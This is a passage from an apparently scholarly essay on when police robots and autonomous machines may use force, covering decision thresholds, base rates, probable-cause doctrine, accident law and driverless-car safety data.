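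When other people's lives are at stake, Tokson would allow deadly force but would have a human direct it in most cases. He also wants courts to consider whether civilians helped write the rules the robots follow.

### Does distance make police more patient?

Within days of the Dallas killing, Scherer described two ways distance could change police behavior. Officers who fear for their lives can panic and shoot when they shouldn't, and an operator in a safe room has no such fear. But risk also discourages force. Commanders think hard before sending pilots into danger, and presumably hesitate less to send drones. Police with armed robots might likewise attack people they would otherwise have waited out.

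The Dallas case gives some support to the second prediction. Borchardt thought that any officer sent down the hallway would die, so without a robot to carry the bomb, police would probably have kept waiting rather than attacked. Nobody can know whether Johnson would then have charged and killed more officers.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes a study by the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues. They showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs, gave each student ten ladybugs in plastic capsules and asked them to kill at least two. The machine was fake, and no ladybugs died. Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others operated it by video from another room, and half of those believed it was across the country. The students beside the machine chose to kill fewer ladybugs. Among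 the others, believing the machine was across the country instead of in the same building made no significant difference. If people behave similarly toward other people, an operator in a van around the corner might feel about as detached as one in another state.

The result doesn't transfer easily to police. Killing a ladybug is very different from killing a person, and the students were safe in both rooms. The experiment tested whether distance reduces people's reluctance to kill. It left out fear, so it can't show whether distance would also prevent panicked shootings, or which effect would be larger. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people who feel physically closer to a potential victim are less willing to sacrifice that person for the greater good. This newer finding has similar limits, because the person choosing in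 the classic dilemmas of this kind also has nothing to fear.

The evidence for patience consists mostly of stories. Wanebo describes a standoff in which, after seven hours, a man with a rifle was lying in a dip in an open field. Police distracted him with a helicopter and loudspeakers, drove a robot up behind him and took the rifle with its claw, and he quickly surrendered. Wanebo notes that police robots have also delivered pizza and cell phones to people in standoffs. In 2026 sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County used a drone with a magnet to disarm a suspect, according to *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026). These cases show that a robot can give police options that an officer wouldn't have. They don't show how often police use those options, because the news mostly covers standoffs with clever endings. No study seems to compare similar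 standoffs with and without robots.

The number of killings by robot is weak evidence of what officers would do if armed robots were as common as Tasers. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control told Newshub that he expected other departments to copy the Dallas tactic (*Dallas police chief defends use of explosive robot*, 2016). Six years later, Dallas was still the only case in the country, but few sieges resemble that one, and hardly any departments had a robot built to carry a weapon.

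Stanley expects police to overuse robots most when the robots carry less-lethal weapons such as Tasers and tear gas. He describes Dallas as the tip of a pyramid, above many more situations in which police might be tempted to use a robot but shouldn't. He argues that police see less at stake with these weapons and may use them in riots, where it is hard to pick out the right person. This seems more plausible than a wave of robot killings. Even behind a screen, an officer has many reasons besides her own safety to hesitate before killing someone. She has fewer reasons to hesitate before using pepper spray, so removing the risk to her could make more difference. A law that only kept guns and explosives off robots would not prevent this overuse.

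## How sure should a machine have to be before it uses force?

Suppose the man in the parking lot reaches into his jacket, and the machine's software estimates a 70% chance that he is about to shoot someone. Whether the machine fires depends on how sure people have required it to be. A short calculation can illustrate what goes into choosing that level of certainty, but it isn't the law. The Supreme Court has avoided putting numbers on such questions.

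### Weighing two mistakes

The machine can go wrong by killing a harmless man or by letting an attacker kill someone else. Let:

- *p* be the probability that the man is a real lethal threat;
- *n* be the number of people he could attack;
- *q* be the chance that each of them dies if he is an attacker and the machine does nothing.

We count the death of any harmless person as a loss of 1 and, for now, an attacker's death as zero. We also assume that a shot always kills the man and always stops the attack.

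If the machine shoots, the expected cost is 1 − *p*, the chance that the man was harmless. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *pqn*, the chance that he is an attacker times the number of people he would then kill on average. Shooting costs less when *pqn* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as saying:

*p* > 1/(1 + *qn*)

Let *q* be 0.5. If an officer and the parking attendant are both in range, *n* is 2 and the threshold is 50%. If a robot replaces the officer, only the attendant is at risk, so *n* is 1 and the threshold rises to 67%. If the attendant has also gone home, the threshold is 100%, and the machine is never allowed to shoot because *p* can't exceed 100%. An estimate of 60% would therefore justify shooting when the officer is there, but not when a robot has replaced her.

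The same formula works for any decision with two kinds of error. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal order of offers or route it elsewhere. When one error is half as bad as the other, the threshold is again two-thirds.

Many people think killing a harmless man is worse than failing to save one. If it is twice as bad, the thresholds rise to 67% with two people at risk and 80% with one.

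The rule can also allow force at very low probabilities. With 50 people at risk and *q* still at 0.5, the machine could shoot at a probability of 4%. For a gunman, *q* should fall as the crowd grows, because he could hardly give each of 50 people an even chance of dying. A man with a bomb might, so *q* could stay at 0.5. Anyone who finds 4% unacceptable needs a minimum threshold that applies however large the crowd is.

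### What an attacker's life counts for

Counting an attacker's death as zero is harsh. If it has a weight *w* instead, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + *qn* − *w*), as long as *qn* is greater than *w*. Otherwise the rule forbids force. With *w* at 0.25, the machine would need to be 57% sure with two people at risk and 80% sure with one. With *w* at 0.5, it could not shoot to save the attendant even if it were certain, because her 50% chance of dying would no longer outweigh his life. Most people would probably find that too strict, so they must put *w* below 0.5.

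Courts weigh similar factors without a formula. *Scott v. Harris*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 2007, began when Victor Harris, a Georgia driver, fled from a deputy who tried to stop him for speeding. After six minutes and nearly ten miles, Deputy Timothy Scott rammed Harris's car off the road, and the crash left Harris quadriplegic. The Court asked how to weigh a perhaps smaller chance of killing many bystanders against a perhaps larger chance of killing one man. It considered the number of lives at risk and each side's "relative culpability", which correspond roughly to *n* and *w*. It admitted that there was "no obvious way to quantify the risks" and found the ramming reasonable.

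Culpability comes in degrees. The philosopher Jennifer Page (2023), in *Defensive Killing by Police*, imagines a bank robber who has shot a teller and lowers his hands toward his waistband when police tell him to raise them. She argues that he has lost part of his claim to share risks equally with innocent people, and that he would have lost less if he had only hit a teller with his pistol. This applies even if he has since thrown the gun away, so a mistake about him would count for less than 1 in the formula.

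Page limits this argument to violent crimes that police know are in progress. She contrasts the robber with a man outside a shop who can't hear the officers through his headphones and reaches into his pocket to turn down the music. She thinks the case for letting police shoot him is extremely weak. The man in the parking lot is somewhere between the two. He only fits a description, so police should not discount his life as if they knew he had threatened the cashier.

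### Waiting for a better look

So far the machine could only shoot or do nothing. Suppose it can also wait a moment and see for certain what the man pulls out. Let *d* be the added chance that each person at risk dies because of the wait. The expected loss is *pdn* from waiting and still 1 − *p* from shooting at once. Shooting at once is better only when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *dn*), which is the first formula with *d* in place of *q*.

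For an officer on foot, *d* is nearly as large as *q*, because an attacker can fire before she reacts. The law allows for this. Page cites *Thompson v. Hubbard* (2001), in which the Eighth Circuit ruled that an officer need not wait to see a weapon before shooting a fleeing suspect who turns and moves as though to draw one. A fast machine could wait at much less risk. The table compares the officer and the machine using invented values of *d*.

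| Who faces the man | People at risk | Added risk to each from waiting | Certainty needed to shoot before looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer on foot | 2 | 40% | 56% |
| Operator of a robot | 1 | 40% | 71% |
| Fast autonomous machine beside an officer | 2 | 2% | 96% |
| Fast autonomous machine without an officer | 1 | 2% | 98% |

With these numbers, reaction speed matters more than the officer's absence. The fast machine should almost always wait for the man's hand to come out, even when an officer is standing next to it. The operator gains much less from waiting because human reactions are slower.

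Waiting has this advantage only if the second look could change the decision. If the man would keep his hand in his pocket and shoot through the cloth, the machine would learn nothing by waiting and the attendant would be in more danger. A second look that left some doubt would help less than the table shows.

The U.S. Supreme Court has not treated waiting as a duty police owe a suspect. Harris argued that the deputies could have kept everyone safe by giving up the chase. The Court answered that they did not have to take that chance and hope for the best.

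### When most alerts are wrong

The formula needs a value for *p*, but a detector's accuracy score doesn't provide one. This would be true even of a detector that caught 99% of guns and wrongly flagged only 1% of unarmed people, which is much better than the ones researchers have tested on security cameras.

Suppose a detector scans 100,000 people, of whom one in 1,000 is armed. It flags 99 of the 100 armed people and 999 of the 99,900 unarmed people, so only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are right. If one person in ten is armed, the same detector correctly flags 9,900 people and wrongly flags 900, so about 92% of its alerts are right.

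The detector is equally good in both cases, but the base rate, the share of people who were armed to begin with, is different. A machine should therefore give an alert less weight on a shopping street than at the scene of an armed robbery. On the street where one person in 1,000 is armed, a second alert would raise the probability that the person is armed to about 91% if its errors were independent of the first alert's. An alert from a second copy of the same software would add much less.

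Even a correct alert shows only that someone has a gun. As Page points out, most people in the United States may legally carry a concealed weapon, and police can't assume that everyone who carries one means harm. If half the armed people at a scene were dangerous, a 92% chance of a gun would mean only a 46% chance of a threat.

Somebody also has to choose the base rate, and the choice could easily be unfair. Software that used neighborhood arrest records would treat the same movement as more threatening in some places than in others. Page discusses the philosopher Renée Jorgensen's argument that Black people have a claim of justice against appearing threatening by default. A machine could violate that claim even if its statistics were correct.

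Police could collect better data. Page suggests analyzing body-camera and dashboard video to measure how often a suspicious hand movement precedes an armed attack in different kinds of encounter. That would give engineers a base rate for the movement itself and would be just as useful for training officers.

### Sharper sight and safer officers

Better perception improves the estimate of *p* but doesn't change the threshold that *p* has to meet. Removing an officer from danger changes the threshold, because it lowers *n*. These are separate reasons to treat machines more strictly than officers, and one can hold without the other.

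A robot's remote operator might have ordinary eyesight and a poor camera. In the parking lot, she should still have to be 67% sure of a threat instead of 50%, because no officer is at risk. An autonomous machine with excellent sight that stands beside an officer should be right more often, but under the simple rule its threshold is still 50%, unless it is also fast enough to wait. So someone who doubts that machines will ever judge better than officers can still want a higher threat threshold for robots. Better perception is mainly a reason to excuse fewer mistakes.

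*Police Shootings* (2019), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, comes close to describing the robot. Another philosopher, Christian Coons, had proposed that officers shoot only when a threat is more likely than not, and argued that this would minimize killings while giving police and civilian lives equal weight. Chappell imagines police who are practically invincible. He argues that because they could wait to be surer at almost no risk to themselves, they would not be giving the two lives equal weight if they shot someone who was 49% likely to be innocent.

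This works for a robot alone with the man. When the attendant is there too, she can be hurt, so the threshold has to account for the risk to her. Sending a machine protects people only if they stay away, and in Dallas officers were still in the hallway when the robot went in.

Chappell then suggests setting the threshold so that the number of police deaths equals the number of mistaken killings. That doesn't follow from valuing lives equally. To minimize deaths, police should keep raising the threshold as long as each increase prevents more deaths of harmless people than it causes among officers and bystanders. When they stop, the numbers of police deaths and mistaken killings might be very unequal.

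### Courts and percentages

Since *Garner*, the law on shooting a fleeing suspect has required probable cause to believe that he is dangerous. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), a drug case, the U.S. Supreme Court called the probable-cause standard "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages".

Judges still put numbers on probable cause, though the numbers vary widely. Cynthia Lee's *Probable Cause with Teeth* (2020) describes a survey of 166 federal judges, published in 1982, in which 52 put the standard at 50% and 44 put it at 40%. Orin Kerr's *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause* (2011) reports that the answers ranged from 10% to 90% and averaged 44.52%. *Judge Boggs and Probable Cause*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, interprets a concurrence by Judge Danny Boggs of the Sixth Circuit as putting the standard at around a 5 to 10% chance of finding evidence.

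The Supreme Court came closest to settling the matter in *Texas v. Brown* (1983), where Justice William Rehnquist wrote that an officer's belief need not be "more likely true than false". Only three other justices joined his opinion, and the point wasn't necessary to the result. But Lee found about 450 lower-court cases that repeat the phrase. She argues that judges should stop following it, partly because such a low standard allows arbitrary arrests and adds to racial disparities.

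These figures mostly concern arrests and searches, where a mistake is serious but seldom fatal. It would be odd if the same probability justified both searching a car and killing its driver. Under the simple rule, 44.52% would be the right threshold for killing if about two and a half people each faced a 50% chance of dying. For 10% to be the right threshold, 18 people would have to face that risk.

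Some judges and scholars think the required certainty should vary with what is at stake. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a dissent that he would try hard to uphold a roadblock that searched every car for a kidnapped child, but not one set up "to salvage a few bottles of bourbon". Judge Richard Posner later described probable cause as "not a point but a zone", in which police have more latitude when the crime is more serious. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a young man with a gun did not justify frisking him, but left open whether a tip about a bomb would need to be as reliable.

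Anthony Amsterdam thought the sliding scale would produce "more slide than scale", and Christopher Slobogin argued that the seriousness of a crime shouldn't by itself affect how certain police must be. The formula partly supports Slobogin. A past robbery matters as evidence that the man is dangerous now, and perhaps as a reason to count his life for less. The threshold otherwise depends on the harm he might still do.

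### Should the law fix a number?

Kerr makes the most careful argument against setting a numerical threshold. He imagines that police ask for a warrant to search a particular Harvard dormitory room, and that their only evidence is a reliable study showing that 60% of the rooms contain marijuana. A judge who knew the threshold was 50% might sign, but a judge relying on intuition would wonder why the police had picked that room and had no more specific evidence about it. They might have investigated the building and found nothing against the student who lives there. Kerr thinks a number would lead judges to ignore this kind of missing information.

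He also recalls a well-known puzzle in which a witness who identifies the color of taxis correctly 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. In that city, 15% of taxis are blue and the rest are green. The chance that the taxi was blue is only about 41%, because green taxis are so much more common, but many people conclude that it is 80%. Jurors who heard that a police robot's detector was "99% accurate" could make the same mistake about a man it had shot.

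Kerr writes about warrants, which judges grant after hearing only from the police. A court reviewing a shooting would hear from both sides and might have the machine's full record. But a manufacturer's accuracy score can leave out as much as a police affidavit can. For example, it may not show which tests the company never ran.

A second objection is that no single threshold suits every case. *In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) argues that a fixed threshold for killing, modeled on proof beyond a reasonable doubt, faces "insurmountable obstacles", and that decision theory offers a better approach. High stakes might justify acting on less certainty. This counts against a statute that requires 90% certainty from every machine in every situation, but not against a formula that accounts for how many people are in danger.

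There is also the problem of saying the number aloud. A legislature that adopted 67% would be accepting that, among people shot right at the threshold, one in three would be harmless. Voters might well refuse, although the vaguer standard for officers may already tolerate as much. In the simulations with ambiguous scenes that Aveni ran, 307 officers shot 38% of the unarmed people they faced, as Page reports. (That is the share of unarmed people who were shot, not the share of shootings that were mistakes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

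Supporters of numerical standards reply that vague verbal ones no longer suit the tools police use. Ric Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, argues that stating probable cause as a percentage would let people debate what the percentage should be and would make the standard the same in different places. He sees no doctrinal barrier to this, which is hard to reconcile with *Pringle*. Erica Goldberg observes that the error rates of drug-sniffing dogs, facial recognition and DNA matching can be measured, but judges can't tell which rates are too high while the standard remains vague.

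An autonomous machine's software will contain a threshold whether or not the law sets one. If the weapon is released whenever an alert exceeds a certain score, that score is the threshold. If engineers train the system on examples and never specify a number, it will still fire at some levels of evidence and not at others.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) found such hidden thresholds in eight language models. The models made predictions, such as whether a hotel booking would be cancelled or a loan approved, and then chose whether to act on each one or pass it to a human. The researchers told them how accurate the predictions were likely to be. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the accuracy passed about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to act only above about 91%. The fitted trend suggested that two other models would act less than half the time even if their predictions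 were certain to be right. Neither the size nor the design of a model predicted its threshold, so a buyer would have had to test for it. The tasks had nothing to do with force, and newer models may behave differently.

How confident a robot must be before it acts can matter more than how it measures that confidence. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) tested software that recognizes what people are doing. When the software could act only on the tenth of its predictions with the highest confidence, its error rate fell from 36.5% to 19.9%. Switching between two ways of measuring confidence changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The paper's method can find the best confidence threshold only after someone has decided how bad a mistake is compared with holding back.

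A legal threshold would not be enough if the machine's estimates were wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in about two-thirds of the cases they measured, and showed that it lowers the real threshold by the same amount. A machine that had to be 67% sure, but overestimated every probability by 20 points, would shoot when the true probability was 47%. Unfamiliar things are even harder to judge. The software that Gaus and colleagues tested was barely better than chance at detecting kinds of activity absent from its training. A rule that set a threshold would therefore also have to require tests of whether the machine is right 67% of the time when its estimate is 67%, including with objects and movements its makers had not anticipated.

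## What has accident law done when machines outperform people?

Accident law decides who pays when someone gets hurt, usually without anyone intending it. Judges have long had to decide cases involving unusually skilled people and new safety devices, and law professors have argued for years about machines that are safer than people. Driverless cars have now made part of that argument a practical question.

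Accident law has two main rules. Under negligence, a person who injures someone has to pay only if she was less careful than a reasonable person would have been. Under strict liability, she has to pay however careful she was. For example, a company that takes every reasonable precaution before spraying crops from the air may still owe money to a bystander harmed by the spray. Since the 1960s, American courts have also held makers and sellers strictly liable for defective products, so the injured person must prove a defect but not carelessness.

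### Unusual skill and new equipment

Negligence law expects skilled people to use their skill. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American accident law, treats skill or knowledge beyond that of most people as a factor in deciding whether someone was reasonably careful. Suppose a professional racing driver skids on her way home and crashes because she didn't try to steer out of the skid, though she easily could have. The fact that most drivers would also have crashed is a poor defense.

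A machine that can tell a phone from a gun in a tenth of a second, but shoots sooner because of a setting its maker chose, is much like the racing driver. This comparison is probably the best support in ordinary law for giving a machine a smaller allowance for mistake than an officer. But the duty extends only to the skills the machine has, so one with excellent aim and mediocre eyesight would have to aim well but would not have to see better than a person. Skill is also only one circumstance among several, so the driver isn't negligent whenever she drives worse than on her best day at the track.

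Negligence law can also require people to buy better equipment. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges toward New York met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio. With one, its crew could have heard the storm warnings and taken shelter in time. Most tug companies on that coast didn't supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, did not accept this as an excuse. Writing for the Second Circuit, he reasoned that a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

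By the same reasoning, a police department couldn't defend a bad weapon detector just by showing that every other department used it. A department might also be careless not to buy a machine, such as a cheap robot that could have carried a camera into a dark building before an officer went in and shot someone in alarm. But Hand was writing about a device that people could already buy and rely on. Robots with cameras may meet that test now, but autonomous machines that judge threats do not, because nobody has shown that they are reliable.

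### Abbott's case for a more lenient rule

If safer machines have to meet higher standards, people may buy fewer of them. The law professor Ryan Abbott (2018) uses this concern to argue for leniency in *The Reasonable Computer*. Suppose a crane operator misjudges where to put down a steel frame and drops it on a passerby. Courts would ask whether the operator was negligent. If a computer ran the crane and made the same mistake, courts would treat the computer as a defective product and hold its maker strictly liable. The mistake therefore costs more when a machine makes it, and buyers pay some of that cost. Abbott argues that once machines are safer than people, the extra cost causes accidents by keeping people in jobs that machines would do more safely.

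He illustrates this with a human driver and a computer driver that each cover ten billion miles. The human causes one death per 100 million miles and the computer one per billion, so together they cause 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer would reduce the total to 101. Replacing the human with a second copy of the original computer would reduce it to 20. At some point, replacing human drivers with computers saves more lives than making the computers safer.

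Abbott's proposal has several parts:

- The maker must first prove that its machine is probably safer, on average, than a person doing the same task.
- Courts then judge what the machine did as if a person had done it, however well or badly the company designed it.
- If the machine's conduct was negligent, the maker pays.
- Strict liability returns if experience contradicts the maker's evidence, for example if a car that should have caused one death per 200 million miles causes one per 50 million.

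Only the overall average matters for the first step. If a driverless car hit white cars more often than people do, but hit fewer cars in total, Abbott would still give its maker the more lenient rule, even in a lawsuit over a collision with a white car.

Abbott may exaggerate how strict the present rule is. In many states, someone suing over a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence. His proposal is still instructive because it would relax the rule for machines to the human standard only after the maker had proved that the machine was safer than a person. Holding police robots to the same standard as officers when they use force would give them an officer's latitude from the first day, without that proof.

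### Holding people to the machine's standard

Abbott's leniency is also temporary. Once machines are safer than people and practical to use, he would judge people by what a machine would have done. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car traveling at 40 miles an hour, and the driver can't stop in time. If a computer driving the same car would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even though no human could have done better. Eventually courts would compare machines with other machines too, and the standard would rise as the machines improved.

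Courts already hold people with below-average abilities to the standard of a reasonable person. In a 1919 Minnesota case, a 77-year-old driver with poor sight and hearing had to pay for running over a seven-year-old boy, because a reasonable driver could have stopped. Compared with a good enough computer, every human driver has below-average abilities. Abbott would make exceptions where no suitable machine existed, the defendant couldn't get one, it cost too much, or there was an overriding reason to use a person, such as a law requiring one. Otherwise people could keep driving, but they would have to pay when they hurt someone.

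If courts treated police this way, the officer on foot in the parking lot would be at fault for shooting when the man reached into his jacket, because a fast machine would have waited to see his hand. Today Abbott's first exception would protect her, since no proven machine of that kind exists. Even if one did, the rule would be a poor fit for officers. An officer on duty can't decline an armed robbery the way a driver can leave the car at home. She can't make her reactions faster either, so she could meet the standard only by waiting and risking death. She also doesn't choose the department's equipment, and in *The T. J. Hooper* the court held the tugs' owner liable for the missing radios.

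It would make more sense to ask whether the department should have sent a machine in her place. Abbott considers judging drivers in a similar way, by whether it was unreasonable to drive at all, but rejects the idea. A computer might be safer in general but worse on ice, and a driver can't always know in advance that there will be ice. That objection is weaker in a siege, where a commander has hours to find out what the scene is like and which machine could handle it.

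A weaker version of the machine's standard could apply to officers sooner. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, discuss robots that monitor their users for tiredness or alcohol. A user who ignores a warning and causes an accident may look negligent, so the monitoring can in effect raise the standard for that user. If an officer wore glasses that displayed the word "phone" before she fired, a court could already count the message among the facts she knew under *Graham*. Gless and Whalen-Bridge also ask how much leeway courts will give people who dislike being bossed around by a machine. An officer should get some leeway, since detectors make mistakes and one could kill her.

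### Reasonable algorithms and strict liability

Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, another legal scholar, shares Abbott's concern that separate rules for people and software can produce odd results when either could make the same decision. To decide which machines product liability should cover, Chagal-Feferkorn (2019) looks at the stages of a decision rather than at autonomy. *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* considers whether the reasons for product liability, such as promoting safety, apply at each stage, such as gathering information, analyzing it and choosing what to do. *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that accounts for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions.

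Such a standard could be stricter than the officer's in one respect and more lenient in another. A court could expect a fast machine to wait until the man's hand comes out of his jacket, but excuse it for missing a nervous tone of voice that any officer would have noticed. That leniency is hard to accept when someone dies as a result. If a machine can't detect things that officers rely on, it may be better not to give it the job.

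Courts would also have to work out what a machine had done and why. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, considers accident law flexible enough for AI but sees AI's opaque decisions as the main difficulty. Abbott avoids much of this difficulty by judging only the machine's conduct. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, also sees no need to overturn the existing rules but would make fault easier to establish. The title plays on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident. A police robot could record everything it detected before it fired. If the injured person could get the recording, the court would have far better evidence than an officer's memory.

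Other scholars prefer strict liability even for machines that work well. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that people owe one another a kind of care that only people can give. Anyone who hands this task to a machine that can't perceive or act like a human has wronged the people it injures and should compensate them, even if using the machine was reasonable. On this view, an innocent man shot by a police robot would have a claim even if the robot made fewer mistakes than officers. That seems fair, because he was harmed by a system meant to protect everyone. But compensation doesn't determine when a machine may shoot, and a city that could afford the payments could go on making the same mistake.

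### How safe must a driverless car be?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a human benchmark for self-driving vehicles. It requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for safer roads overall. In June 2025 the Department for Transport began collecting views on the principles and announced that companies could pilot driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. It planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

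A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The standard is therefore higher than "safer than people" but doesn't require superhuman driving. A similar rule for police machines would compare them with a good officer. That would be stricter than *Graham*, which permits anything a reasonable officer could have done, including choices that most good officers would avoid.

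The best evidence on whether machines can pass such a test comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The human figure is adjusted upward for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

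An outside study by IIHS, an insurance industry research institute, found much the same. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. Results for all police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also warned that the country's patchwork of crash data makes such comparisons difficult, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

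The advantage also depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, compared with an expected 169. (The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.)

In November 2026 California took Waymo's cars off its freeways anyway. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of them had driven into lanes closed for construction on Route 101, and that another incident had involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video in which a Waymo car tried to get past police holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated entries into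 construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide.

People drive into construction zones too, but a sober, attentive driver would rarely try to pass a police roadblock. The problem would not have shown up in Waymo's safety figures, which compare only crashes on surface streets and so leave out cars that enter a closed lane without hitting anyone. The state had also restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company took corrective steps, but the problem came back.

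Unlike the British benchmark, California's order didn't depend on how Waymo compared with human drivers. The department acted on one dangerous pattern and will lift the restriction when Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. For armed machines, a regulator would need both approaches. A detector with a good average could still regularly mistake one kind of phone for a gun, and checking only for dangerous patterns wouldn't show whether the machine was better than an officer overall.

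### Could a stricter rule cost lives?

Waymo's figures show why Abbott's worry is serious. In 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 377 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 67. Suppose a stricter rule forced Waymo to halve its rate but made its rides more expensive, so that people drove some of those miles themselves. If they drove more than about a tenth of the miles, there would be more injury crashes than without the stricter rule.

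The same can happen with police machines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1,000 encounters like the one in the parking lot, officers would kill 10 harmless people and a machine would kill 4. A stricter standard would reduce the machine's figure to 2 but make the machine more expensive.

| Rule for machines | Encounters handled by machines | Encounters handled by officers | Harmless people killed |
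|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Parity | 1,000 | 0 | 4 |
| Stricter rule, few machines bought | 250 | 750 | 8 |
| Stricter rule, most machines bought | 900 | 100 | 2.8 |

The stricter rule saves lives only if machines still handle more than 750 of the encounters. But the table is based on a fixed total of 1,000 encounters. If a lenient rule made armed machines so convenient that police sent them to 2,500, the machines would kill 10 harmless people, as many as the officers did in 1,000.

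The objection also depends on how a legislature makes the standard stricter. Testing a machine on thousands of people pulling phones out of jackets costs money, and so does compensating everyone it shoots by mistake. Requiring a fast machine to wait for the man's hand to appear costs almost nothing, because it is a software setting. Abbott's argument is therefore a reason to be careful about expensive requirements, but it hardly counts against a higher threat threshold.

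### Why a shooting differs from a crash

Crashes are a by-product of travel, but police who arm a machine intend it to hit someone, and the law has separate rules for deliberate harm. A person who shoots someone must normally justify that particular shot, for example as self-defense, although a reasonable mistake about the threat can excuse it. She cannot justify it by showing that she shoots fewer innocent people than her neighbors do.

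In Abbott's example, a safer driverless car hits white cars somewhat more often. That may be tolerable, because the owners of white cars benefit from safer roads too. But if a police robot killed fewer harmless people in total yet mistook Black men's phones for guns more often than officers do, Abbott's test would still give its maker the lenient rule, even in a lawsuit by the family of one of those men. Few people would accept that result, and a court concerned with equal treatment shouldn't accept it.

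Consent is a weak way to distinguish police shootings from driverless car accidents. The people police shoot haven't consented to the risk, but neither have pedestrians who share the road with Waymo's cars, and accident law protects them as well as the passengers who choose to ride. A stronger distinction is who benefits and who bears the risk. Almost everyone crosses streets and gains from safer traffic, but the people whom police mistake for threats are a much smaller group, and those who live in heavily policed neighborhoods face more of the risk.

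Abbott's argument also assumes that businesses compare the cost of a machine with the cost of a worker. A taxi company that injures people pays higher insurance premiums and loses passengers. A police department doesn't compete for customers, and taxpayers usually cover what it owes. A lenient rule might therefore do less to encourage police departments to adopt safer machines than it would for taxi companies, and the law has to supply some of the pressure for safety that customers supply elsewhere. But the companies that make the machines respond to costs. If every mistake led to large payments, some might sell only unarmed robots, which opponents of armed robots would consider a success.

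Abbott would make the maker prove that its machine is safer than a person, and let injured people challenge that proof with evidence from the machine's actual use. This requirement suits police better than the leniency he proposes, but no maker of an armed police machine has published evidence that could meet it.

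## Would a rule of strict necessity suit machines better?

Many human officers already work under stricter rules than *Graham*, which doesn't require them to choose the least force, so lawmakers who want a stricter rule for machines could adapt an existing one. Under a necessity rule, an officer may use deadly force only when nothing milder would work. In *Police Use of Force Policies Across America*, Sutton and Dahir (2025) reviewed the 2023 force policies of police departments in the 100 largest American cities and found that 48% had some version of a "necessary" standard and 54% made deadly force a last resort. A few states have also written necessity into law.

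### What California means by "necessary"

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 392* (2019) rewrote section 835a of the state's Penal Code, which determines when a killing by police is justified. Under the bill, an officer may use deadly force only when she reasonably believes it is necessary to defend someone against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to catch a person fleeing after a felony that caused or threatened such harm. In the second case, she must also reasonably believe that the person will kill or seriously injure someone unless police catch him immediately.

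Officers must also use "other available resources and techniques" when a reasonable officer would consider them safe and feasible. A threat is imminent only if the person appears to have the ability, opportunity and intent to attack at once. Fear of future harm isn't enough, "no matter how great the fear", so Dallas police would have had more trouble justifying the bomb under California's law. Courts must consider what the officer did before she used force, which partly answers the question *Barnes* left open. Police also may not kill someone who is a danger only to himself.

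The California legislature kept much of *Graham*. Courts still judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer, ignore hindsight and allow for quick judgments. The law also doesn't define "necessary". An earlier bill, AB 931, would have defined it as having no reasonable alternative, and another bill in the 2019–2020 session proposed something similar. Lexipol (2019), a company that writes policies for police departments, told clients that the key clause "essentially mirrors" *Graham*. That makes the law sound weaker than it is, since *Graham* imposes no duty to use other techniques, but a court could interpret "necessary" narrowly or broadly.

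Washington State was more explicit in 2021, when its legislature tied necessity to the absence of a reasonably effective alternative. A Maryland law passed the same year requires all police force, deadly or not, to be necessary and proportional.

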